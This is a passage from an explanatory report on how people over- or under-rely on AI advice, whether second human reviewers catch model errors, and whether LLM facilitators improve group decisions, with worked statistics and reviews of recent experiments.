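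Checking also lets Mara learn what p is, a benefit the rule leaves out. If she stops checking altogether, she won't find out when an update makes the model worse. So an occasional check can be worth doing even when it takes more effort than that day's benefit justifies.

On this view, some of what looks like bias in the flight simulator students may have been a reasonable way to use limited attention. They lost nothing by making mistakes, and the aid announced 94% of events, so they rarely learned anything new by watching the gauges. The pilots are harder to defend this way, since they said afterwards that a warning alone didn't justify shutting down the engine.

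### How to measure reliance

Measuring reliance requires knowing what a person would have answered without the model. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. This gives two measures. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right.

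Suppose Tomas and Ines each judge whether 100 changes are safe, see the model's verdict on each, and then make a final decision. To keep the comparison simple, both give the same initial answers.

| First answers | Cases | Tomas right at the end | Ines right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person right, model wrong | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Person wrong, model right | 30 | 24 | 15 |
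| Person and model both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 74 |

Tomas's relative self-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and his relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Ines scores 90% and 50%. She resists bad advice much better, but Tomas gets more answers right because the model was right in 30 of the 40 cases where it disagreed with them. If the ten cases where the model was wrong included a serious privacy leak, the shop might still prefer Ines's judgement.

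The model alone would also have got 80 right, because Tomas corrected six of its mistakes but rejected its correct advice six times. Someone who always knew which of the two answers to believe would have got 90 right.

These measures don't cover cases where both were wrong, or problems that the model never mentions, such as the log. Asking people to record their own answer first, which designers use as a safeguard, may also change how they treat the advice. Reliance could therefore be better in these experiments than at work, where most people see the model's answer straight away.

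### Experiments with language models

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for an experiment on how physicians respond to flawed advice from ChatGPT-4o. According to Sánchez, the experiment randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions or ignore them. One group got the suggestions unaltered, while the other got suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

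The physicians who got the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately. They had training and were free to ignore the model, so neither training nor that freedom is enough to prevent over-reliance. The trial had no group of untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the training helped. As with the mammograms, the comparison is with people who received good advice, so it can't show how the physicians would have done with no advice.

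*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, also planted errors in three of six cases. This time all the physicians got the flawed suggestions, but half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each case. Three other language models supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

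The traffic light gave physicians an estimate of the checking rule's p for each case. The improvement suggests that some of them followed bad advice because they couldn't tell which suggestions were risky. But the physicians received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. It also had no group with error-free suggestions, so it doesn't measure how much harm the errors did.

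People can also fail to benefit from a model that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Sánchez reports that the physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

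The physicians with access to GPT-4 would have scored far higher if they had copied its answers. They may have asked it poor questions, or stuck to their own first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. In the second case, anchoring would have led to under-reliance, because the first answer was their own. The trial didn't test either explanation. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is better evidence of how people use advice than of what current models can do.

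The evidence on ordinary office work is mostly self-reported. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves said they did more.

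This fits the idea that people check less when they think p is low. It doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people careless, because the survey measured both at the same time and relied on people's own accounts. Less critical thinking is also sometimes sensible, as when someone barely reads a model's draft of a lunch invitation.

### When people reject good advice

Some experiments find the opposite of automation bias. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

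These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the aversion experiments, people saw the forecasts next to the correct results, so they knew when the model had erred. The students in the flight simulator had to notice the aid's errors for themselves. People may lose too much trust in a model when they see it make a mistake, but they lose none if they don't notice the mistake. They could therefore accept a model's mistakes when these are rare and well written.

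Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 studies that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

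Combining people with an AI tended to give better results than people alone when the people were better at the task, and worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

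People who know a task well are probably also better at telling which advice to reject, though the averages can't prove this is the reason. The explanation fits what happened at the shop, where Tomas knew what the gift-card line was for and Mara didn't.

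## Do several human reviewers catch what one would miss?

Many teams count on their members to know different things, so that if a model misleads one reviewer, another will notice. A second reviewer gives a lot of protection when the two make their mistakes independently. But if both have read the same model's comments, they may overlook the same things.

### The arithmetic of a second reader

Suppose Tomas and Ines each miss 30% of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, a bug gets past both of them 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The second reader catches 70% of what the first misses.

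Now suppose a model comments first. On half the changes, Tomas and Ines both look only where the model pointed, and each then misses 80% of the bugs it didn't flag. On the other half they read everything, as before. The share of unflagged bugs that gets past both is

0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 36.5%

This is four times as high as before, partly because each reviewer has become worse. On average, each now misses 55% of unflagged bugs, and two independent reviewers with that average would jointly miss 0.55² = 30.25%. The remaining 6.25 percentage points arise because their attention lapses on the same changes. For any two reviewers with the same habits,

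joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across changes

Here the variance is 0.25², or 6.25%. The second reader still helps, but now catches only about a third of what the first would miss.

The team can reduce the joint miss rate by changing who sees the model's comments. These are the results for unflagged bugs under different arrangements:

| What the reviewers do | Bugs that both miss |
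|---|---|
| Both read everything | 9% |
| Only Tomas sees the comments, and he looks only at flagged lines on half the changes | 16.5% |
| Both see the comments, but their attention lapses on different halves | 24% |
| Both see the comments, and their attention lapses on the same half | 36.5% |

Keeping Ines from seeing the comments helps more than adding a third reviewer. A third reviewer who sees the comments and behaves like the other two would only lower the figure from 36.5% to about 27%.

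These figures leave out the bugs that the model does flag. Suppose the team fixes all of those, and the unflagged ones are no harder to find than the rest. The team then does better with the model than without it if the model flags more than about 75% of all bugs. If Ines doesn't see the comments, it needs to flag only about 45%. A good enough model can therefore make up for the inattention that comes with it. (Experiments on code review have measured how strongly flagged lines attract reviewers' attention.)

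### Two people with the same computer aid

Skitka's second flight experiment, which tested the effects of training, also compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As before, the computer aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

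Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly in how many unannounced events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. Across the whole experiment, the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

Missing 1.85 of six events is a miss rate of 31%, close to the 30% in the invented example. Two people with that rate, watching independently, would both miss about 10% of events, or 0.6 of the six. The scores varied widely, but a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals would probably have revealed an improvement that large, though it might have missed an improvement of half an event. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the second person was not an independent check, but weaker evidence that a second person doesn't help at all.

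The multiplication problems made the test hard because the second student could never concentrate on the gauges. But second reviewers at work often have other tasks too.

The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports the same result, but the design matches so closely that this is probably the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. NASA also ran a parallel simulation with pilots in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the simulation can't show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

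One possible reason for these results is social loafing between the two people. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* tested this with 46 people who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated process. Some did this alone, while others believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process. A third group believed this too, but also expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report back on it.

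People who merely believed they had a crewmate checked the automation less than either of the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The group that expected feedback kept checking, so having a colleague on the same task doesn't always make people check less.

Adding a second person may not increase the total amount of checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a similar study in which two people together did not check significantly more of the automation's decisions than one person did alone. At the shop, Tomas and Ines might each skip the log because they expect the other to read it. They would have another reason to skip it if they also thought the model had checked it.

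### When the first reader is a machine

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also loaf when their partner is a robot. In the experiment, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The pictures were blurry, and the students used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, so the researchers could record how much of each board the students examined and for how long.

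About half the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. In fact, the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect correctly for the first three-quarters of the session, but left five of the 24 defects unmarked in the last quarter.

Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and students who followed the robot found 3.30. This is a small to moderate effect (r = 0.29), and the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Judging by the reported test statistic, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

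Both groups spent about the same time on each board, examined roughly 90% of it, and said they had worked hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students in the robot group kept looking but took in less of what they saw. If they are right, a team can't detect this kind of loafing by checking how long a reviewer had a file open. Ines could scroll through all forty lines at her usual speed and still not notice that one of them writes email addresses to the log.

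The robot would still have been a useful partner if it had really done the inspection. In the last quarter, it marked 19 of the 24 defects, and the students found 3.30 of the other five on average. Provided the students left the correct marks in place, together they caught 22.3 defects, or 93%, while students working alone found about 80% over the whole experiment. But 1.70 defects got past both the robot and the student, more than twice the 0.77 that would have done so if the robot group had searched as well as the solo group.

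The solo group saw no marks, so the study can't show whether the idea of a partner or the marks themselves lowered the students' attention. An earlier experiment, described by Cymek and colleagues, suggests that a robot's company alone may not be enough to lower attention. People packed gift bags alone, with another person or with a robot, and their measured performance was much the same in each case, though they tended to report making less effort with the robot. Unlike the marks on the circuit boards, the robot didn't show them where to look.

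### Loafing with a chatbot

A language model does different work from a robot that marks defects, so people may respond to it differently. Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026), in *Generative AI as a Teammate*, had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas with a chatbot's help on Discord, a text-chat platform. Some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase social loafing.

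If most members of the seven groups put in real effort, that is enough to show that a chatbot doesn't always make a group idle. But seven groups can't show that loafing is rare, or that chatbots don't increase it on average. Members of a group influence one another, so 28 people in seven conversations provide much less evidence than 28 people working separately. Even if none of the seven groups had loafed at all, serious loafing could still occur in about a third of such groups, because at that rate a sample of seven would include no loafing group about 6% of the time.

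The task also differs from review. Building on a chatbot's campaign idea is useful even if the idea was unsound, but a reviewer who builds on its mistaken claim that the gift-card line is redundant makes the error worse. Participants can therefore be fully engaged and still over-rely on the model, and a measure of effort wouldn't show it.

### Pairs that did catch more

Two inspectors did better than one in both of Cymek's own experiments. Participants searched simulated X-ray images for a rotated letter E hidden in visual noise, with the letter F as a decoy. The target appeared in 10% of the images. In each experiment, about 20 people searched alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

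In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets. A first and a second inspector together found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people each independently found 40%. Knowing that someone else would inspect the same images did not noticeably reduce anyone's effort.

In the second experiment, which had 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped, with nine targets still to find. Second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of these targets, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. First and second inspectors together found an average of 6.06.

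Cymek formed these pairs by combining the scores of people who had never worked together. The first inspectors had seen no marks, so at most one member of each pair had learned to expect help from a reliable partner. This resembles the arrangement where only Tomas sees the model's comments. In Skitka's experiment, both students watched the same aid. This difference may help explain why Cymek's pairs did better, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

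Workload is another likely reason. Cymek describes two earlier experiments in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second checkers checked far less when they could see the results of a highly reliable partner, but as much as people working alone when they couldn't. Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

The first reader's reliability also seems to matter. In a study of document checking that Cymek cites, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been very accurate, but not when the first had been less accurate. If this also applies to models, a human second reader will add less as the model improves, because they will check less carefully for its remaining mistakes. The total number of missed errors could still fall.

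Adding a second reader can also increase false alarms. In Cymek's second experiment, pairs raised 4.28 false alarms on average, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. Some studies of mammograms found that a second radiologist slightly increased cancer detection, but others found no increase, or one outweighed by additional false alarms. One study found that detection was marginally better when the second radiologist didn't know the first one's verdict, but there were also slightly more false alarms.

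### Second opinions on a model's advice

A second person can also respond to the model's advice instead of repeating the whole review. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three online experiments in *Does More Advice Help?*. In the first, 428 people judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI model's verdict on each review, and 15 of the 20 verdicts were right. Three of the four groups also saw the verdict of another person, who had judged the reviews without seeing the AI's answers. Depending on the group, that person's verdicts matched the AI's often, about half the time or seldom.

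Second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The table shows both changes in standard deviations, relative to people who saw only the AI's verdict. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How often the peer agreed with the AI | Fall in over-reliance | Rise in under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 51% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

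Overall accuracy did not change significantly. Over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, but the fall could only improve accuracy on the five reviews that the AI got wrong, while the rise could reduce accuracy on the other 15.

People seem to have responded to a peer's disagreement with the AI whether or not the peer was right. They became less likely to follow the AI after a peer disagreed with it, even when the AI was correct. The peers who seldom agreed with the AI reduced over-reliance the most, although they were poor judges. If the AI is right on 15 of the 20 reviews, a peer who agrees with it on only six can be right on at most 11. A colleague who objects to everything could therefore make a team less dependent on the model without improving the team's decisions.

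The participants may also have paid unusually little attention. Half of them finished in under three minutes, although the 20 reviews came to nearly 6,000 words. That is too little time to read them all, so many participants must have skimmed the text and relied heavily on the verdicts. Careful reviewers might make better use of a second opinion, but someone who has to approve a long pull request on a Friday evening might do no better than these participants.

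In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from a peer and others that it came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference, and two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than people who had none. The second opinions came from people under both labels, so the result doesn't show that a second model is as good as a second person. A real second model might make the same mistakes as the first, and the team would then see no disagreement.

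Lu and colleagues then let 336 people choose when to see a second opinion. Across the whole sample, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. Among those who asked for an opinion at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only if the peers usually agreed with the AI. Those who chose to ask may have differed from the rest in other ways, even though the researchers compared them with similar people who had no second opinions.

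In all three experiments, the second opinion was only a one-word verdict, "positive" or "negative". Participants couldn't ask the peer for reasons, and the peer couldn't respond to the AI's answer. If Tomas could only tell Mara "keep the line", she would have to choose between his word and the model's. In a discussion, he could explain what the line prevents, and she could check that herself.

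## Does a model in the discussion help a group decide?

A discussion lets colleagues explain their reasons, but it helps only if the people who know relevant facts mention them. Tomas knows what the gift-card line prevents, and Ines knows who reads the log. If either stays quiet in a meeting about the refund code, the others may agree on a bad change. A model in the meeting could prompt them to share these facts, but it could also offer its own opinions, which would give the group another source of mistakes.

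### A decision that nobody can get right alone

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with the hidden profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if members share facts that each holds privately. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, used a version about hiring a professor. Three people choose among candidates A, B and C, each rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes. The participants know that the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings.

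Everyone sees the ratings for four attributes, such as publications. Each person also sees two that the others don't, such as teaching and mentorship. This is how the exceptional ratings are spread:

| Who sees the ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first member | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second member | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the third member | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

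The first member sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, and so prefers A. By the same count, the second prefers B and the third prefers C. They tie if they vote straight away, but A wins if they pool their facts.

Groups often fail at such tasks, which require them to pool facts. They spend much of their time on what everyone already knows, partly because a fact seems more reliable when someone else can confirm it. They also tend to bargain over their first choices instead of comparing evidence.

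### A facilitator that didn't know the ratings

Córdova and colleagues recruited 414 people online and analysed 138 groups of three, who discussed the candidates by text. A third of the groups had no help. In another third, a language model sent each member private messages, and in the rest it posted to the whole group.

The software checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 on how much each would help at that moment. A summary scored higher if people were discussing several attributes at once or asking what they had covered. A nudge scored higher if someone had gone quiet. A devil's advocate message, which makes the case for a rival candidate, scored higher if everyone had agreed quickly without objection.

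If the highest-scoring kind of message scored above 70, the model wrote one in fewer than 75 words. For example, scores of 55 for a summary, 80 for a nudge and 30 for a devil's advocate would lead to a nudge. If someone posted while the model was writing, the software discarded the model's draft and started again with the updated conversation.

The model never received the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best candidate until the members shared them with one another. But in the public version, its instructions listed all ten attributes and which member held which ones. In the private version, they listed only the public attributes and the two held by the person it was helping. A facilitator at the shop would have no such list. It could prompt Ines for anything she had to add, but its instructions wouldn't identify her as the person to ask about the log.

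Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for A. With the private version of the model, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the same number did with the public version. If we combine the two versions, the improvement is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41. The true benefit could be modest or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Groups with the public facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private messages averaged 1.9, and their difference from groups without help could easily be chance. But they repeated public facts only about half as often, after allowing for how much they discussed.

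Participants also rated the public version higher on all eight questions about the facilitator, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in whether it felt like collaborating. One person in the private condition disliked that the model "had different responses for every group member".

### Better choices or more agreement?

Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. A facilitator could therefore raise the success rate by helping more groups agree, even if the groups that agreed were no more likely to be right.

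The paper reports how much the model raised the odds of a unanimous vote, and only one set of whole numbers fits those odds ratios and their confidence intervals. The groups must have voted as follows:

| Final vote | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| All three for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

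Half the groups without the model were unanimous, compared with more than 80% of the groups that had it as a facilitator. Among the unanimous groups, 65% chose the right candidate without the model, 70% with its private messages and 68% with its public ones. The model therefore seems to have helped mostly by getting groups to agree. Slightly more groups also agreed on a wrong candidate when they had the model, though a difference that small could be chance.

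The benefit may still be real. The groups that agreed only because of the facilitator may have been the ones that found the task hardest, and getting two-thirds of those right would be a good result. The facilitator would also help a hiring committee that needs a unanimous vote. But a team that decides by majority might gain much less, because some of the groups that split without a facilitator may have had two votes for A anyway.

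Information sharing can't fully explain the improvement either. By Córdova and colleagues' count, all three members had seen enough by the end to prefer A in 15 of the groups without help, 19 of those with public messages and 12 of those with private messages. Yet the groups with private messages did just as well as those with public ones. They suggest that private messages may help people take seriously the facts that contradict their first choice, but the experiment didn't test this.

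The experiment also can't show which messages helped. Almost everyone saw a summary. Nudges reached 22% of participants in the private condition and 59% in the public one, and devil's advocate messages reached 56% and 76%. The participants were strangers who typically talked for less than eight minutes, so the experiment didn't test the model in groups that included old friends or a boss.

The experiment shows that groups can benefit from a well-behaved facilitator. Its most important limit for over-reliance is that it did not test a facilitator that steers towards a wrong answer, so we don't know whether groups would notice one.

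### More facts without better choices

A larger experiment found that a model can get people to share more without improving their decision. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host an international sporting event. Each city had a mix of good, bad and neutral facts, ten in all. The number of good facts minus the number of bad ones was 6 for Eldoron, 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But each person saw only some of the facts, and those facts made Myloria look best.

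Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a person without special training or OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone was heard and keep track of pros and cons. Neither had the facts about the cities.

| Help | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups that chose Eldoron |
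|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| Model | 61% | 23% |

Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. In a typical discussion, 68% of the model's messages addressed a specific participant, compared with 25% of the human facilitator's. Some participants appreciated being prompted to speak, but others found it uncomfortable.

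The differences in how often groups chose Eldoron could easily be due to chance, but the study is large enough to make a big benefit unlikely in this setting. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect, compared with no help, runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6, whereas Córdova and colleagues found a gain of 24.

Sharing more facts may have failed to help because the extra facts hardly changed which city the evidence favoured. If every group had added up the facts it mentioned, 60% of those without help and 63% of those with the model would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups therefore had enough evidence to choose correctly but picked another city. Alsobay and colleagues found that a point in Myloria's favour was much more strongly associated with the final choice than a point in Eldoron's. People may have kept giving more weight to whatever supported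 their first impression.

Córdova and colleagues think their facilitator did better because it chose when to speak and argued against early agreement. That may be true, but their task was also easier. One member of each group preferred the right candidate from the start, whereas in the city task nobody's facts favoured Eldoron. Their participants also knew exactly how to turn the ratings into a decision, while those choosing a city had to judge for themselves how much a humid climate matters.

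Disagreement was also less of a problem in the city task, where all five members reported the same group decision in about 90% of the groups. If the hiring facilitator mainly helped people agree, it would have had little to add there. A fair comparison would run both facilitators on both tasks with the same model.

### A member with facts of its own

A model can also join the discussion and supply facts the group needs. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this with 215 students in 81 teams, who met in person to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good attributes and three bad ones. The other three each had four good and six bad.

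Twenty-five teams consisted of three people who each had different facts about the candidates. Another 28 teams had three people with the same sets of facts, plus a chatbot called Alex, which had all the facts and recommended Gamma. In the last 28 teams, Alex replaced the third person and had only that person's facts, which led it to recommend someone else. The students could ask Alex questions on a laptop, but nobody told them how much information it had.

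With the fully informed Alex, 67.9% of teams chose Gamma, compared with 28.0% of teams without AI. With the partly informed Alex, 28.6% did, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The first result is encouraging for the decision but provides little evidence about facilitation, because Alex had all the facts, knew the rule for comparing candidates and recommended the right one. A team that had such a system and knew it was fully informed could skip the meeting and ask it for the answer. Teams without that assurance rejected Alex's correct recommendation about a fifth of the time.

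The partly informed Alex is more like a real colleague, or a model that has read the code but doesn't know who can see the log. Teams with this version mentioned 58% of the privately held facts, compared with 39% in the teams without AI. As with the host cities, people shared more information but didn't make better choices. Every team that chose Gamma had a member who preferred it before the discussion began.

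In about 41% of cases, these teams chose the candidate that Alex wrongly recommended. Teams with the fully informed version chose its recommended candidate 79% of the time, so people weren't accepting Alex's advice blindly. The 41% includes every choice that matched the recommendation, so some of those teams may have already preferred that candidate.

The students might have done best to accept Alex's facts and reject its recommendation. The facts were accurate and the team needed them. But no human in the room could confirm them, and Zercher and colleagues suggest that this made people suspicious of Alex as a whole. A team can therefore rely too little on a model's information and too much on its conclusion at the same time.

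Alex ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A newer model might explain its facts better or ask what the humans knew before recommending anyone. The teams with the partly informed Alex also had only two people, so they differed from the other teams in more than what the AI knew. With so few teams, the partly informed Alex could have raised or lowered the success rate by more than 20 percentage points without the experiment clearly showing it.

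### Ideas and choices at Procter & Gamble

The evidence looks better when the work is to create something. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants developed ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging, in one-day online workshops in 2024. Some worked alone, and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial person. Roughly half of each group could use a tool built on GPT-4.

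Experts scored the quality of each proposal without knowing how it was produced. The table shows the average scores, in standard deviations, relative to those of people who worked alone without AI.

| Who did the work | Gain in quality |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. When AI was available, adding a second person barely raised average quality, and the difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.24). People who used AI wrote proposals more than twice as long as those of people working alone without it, and the experts may have scored them higher partly for the extra detail.

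AI did seem to help people see beyond their own speciality. Without it, technical staff working alone tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. With it, the two groups proposed much the same mix. (The experiment also measured people's emotions, which matter for how colleagues treat one another.)

One step in the workshops resembled a group decision. Everyone began with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. Even so, people with AI picked better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better.

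This pattern fits the earlier finding that people and AI work better together when creating something than when making a decision. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the tool may have praised people's first ideas, or that people understand an idea less well if they didn't fully develop it themselves. But participants may not have used the AI to choose among their ideas. A company could therefore use a model to help write proposals but still have reason to doubt that it would help a committee choose between them.

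### Helping with the process and supplying the answer

Alsobay and colleagues distinguish two ways a facilitator can help. Process interventions organise the discussion, for example by keeping time or inviting quiet members to speak. Content interventions add the facilitator's own judgement or information. Process interventions seem safer because people still supply the facts and make the decision.

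The experiments support this distinction less than one might hope:

| Decision | What the AI did | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Facilitated when it judged this useful | 32.6% | 56.5% |
| Host city | Facilitated on a schedule | 31% | 23% |
| Pilot | Joined with all the facts | 28.0% | 67.9% |
| Pilot | Joined with one person's facts | 28.0% | 28.6% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the four kinds of help. But each kind of help succeeded once and failed once, so whether a model helps with the process or the content doesn't by itself predict whether a group will benefit.

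The hiring facilitator also did more than organise the discussion. It was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, and the rule was to choose the candidate with the most. Once the members had shared everything, an accurate summary practically contained the answer. Code review has no such rule, so Mara can't tell which comment matters most from a list of four comments about variable names and one about the log.

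Using a language model as a devil's advocate is another mixed case. The idea comes partly from a 2024 experiment by Chiang, Lu and colleagues. According to Alsobay and colleagues, the model in that experiment brought opposing opinions into group decisions. The model's objection may differ from the answer it would otherwise give, but it still supports a particular option, so this is a content intervention by Alsobay and colleagues' definition.

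Such objections can do harm when the group is already right. In the hiring task, the model challenged early agreement without information on whether the group had chosen well. Suppose 65 of 100 early agreements are right. If objections lead 10% of those groups to switch to a wrong answer, the groups lose 6.5 correct decisions. Objections would then have to correct nearly 19% of the 35 wrong agreements to make up for the loss. A devil's advocate is therefore most useful when groups are often wrong, or when groups that are right have good enough reasons to keep their answer.

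A model can also write the group's conclusion. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts a statement on a social or political question that all members of a group might accept. The members criticise the draft, and the model revises it. Córdova and colleagues contrast such systems with their own facilitator because groups that approve a drafted statement depend more directly on the model's output.

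There is a good case for this method when no answer is objectively correct. If people disagree about a public policy, a statement they can all accept is worth having, and the round of criticism lets them restore what the first draft left out. In a review, though, a statement that everyone accepts can still be wrong. People may also approve a vague statement and think they have settled their disagreement. Mara, Tomas and Ines could all accept that the shop must protect customers' data while still disagreeing about whether the support firm may see email addresses.

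To test whether process help is safer, researchers would need to give a facilitator a deliberate fault. In the hiring task, for example, its summary could leave out the exceptional rating for A that only the third member saw at the start. All three candidates would then appear to have three exceptional ratings. If the summary went to the whole group, the third member could correct it for everyone, but if each person got a private summary, the third member might spot the mistake without realising that the other two had received it too.

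## How does a model change the way human colleagues treat one another?

A model can affect a team even when everything it posts is correct. In the first review at the shop, Ines asked why Mara had kept the gift-card line, and Tomas explained. If a model had answered first, Ines would have learned the same fact, but she might not have found out that Tomas is the person to ask about gift cards, and Tomas wouldn't have noticed that she didn't know. Neither loss would show in that week's decisions, so researchers have to look for such changes in how people talk to one another and how they feel about their team.

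### An AI's words in later conversations

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova tested whether an AI's influence extends to conversations between people, an effect they call spillover. In their first experiment, 97 people on an American campus used ChatGPT-4o to answer five customer complaints. It gave some participants, chosen at random, suggestions for warm, empathic replies and gave the rest suggestions for formal ones. Each person then talked to an experimenter about the task for about five minutes, face to face and without the AI.

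People who have just handled the same complaints will use many of the same words even if ChatGPT has not influenced them, so the researchers compared each spoken statement with both the speaker's own ChatGPT session and that of a random person from the other group. If ChatGPT's style did not affect how people spoke, the two overlaps should be equal on average. On average, a statement shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own session and 2.79 with the other person's (p = 0.0185).

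The effect is about one extra word in every five statements. Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word statement, which seems too high. Their regression estimates a 16% increase (95% confidence interval about 1% to 36%), and 16% of 2.79 words is less than half a word. Participants had also just written to customers in one style or the other, so some of the overlap may come from describing their own replies. This is good evidence that an AI's style can carry over into a later conversation, but that conversation was with an experimenter rather than a colleague, so it doesn't show a change in how colleagues treat one another.

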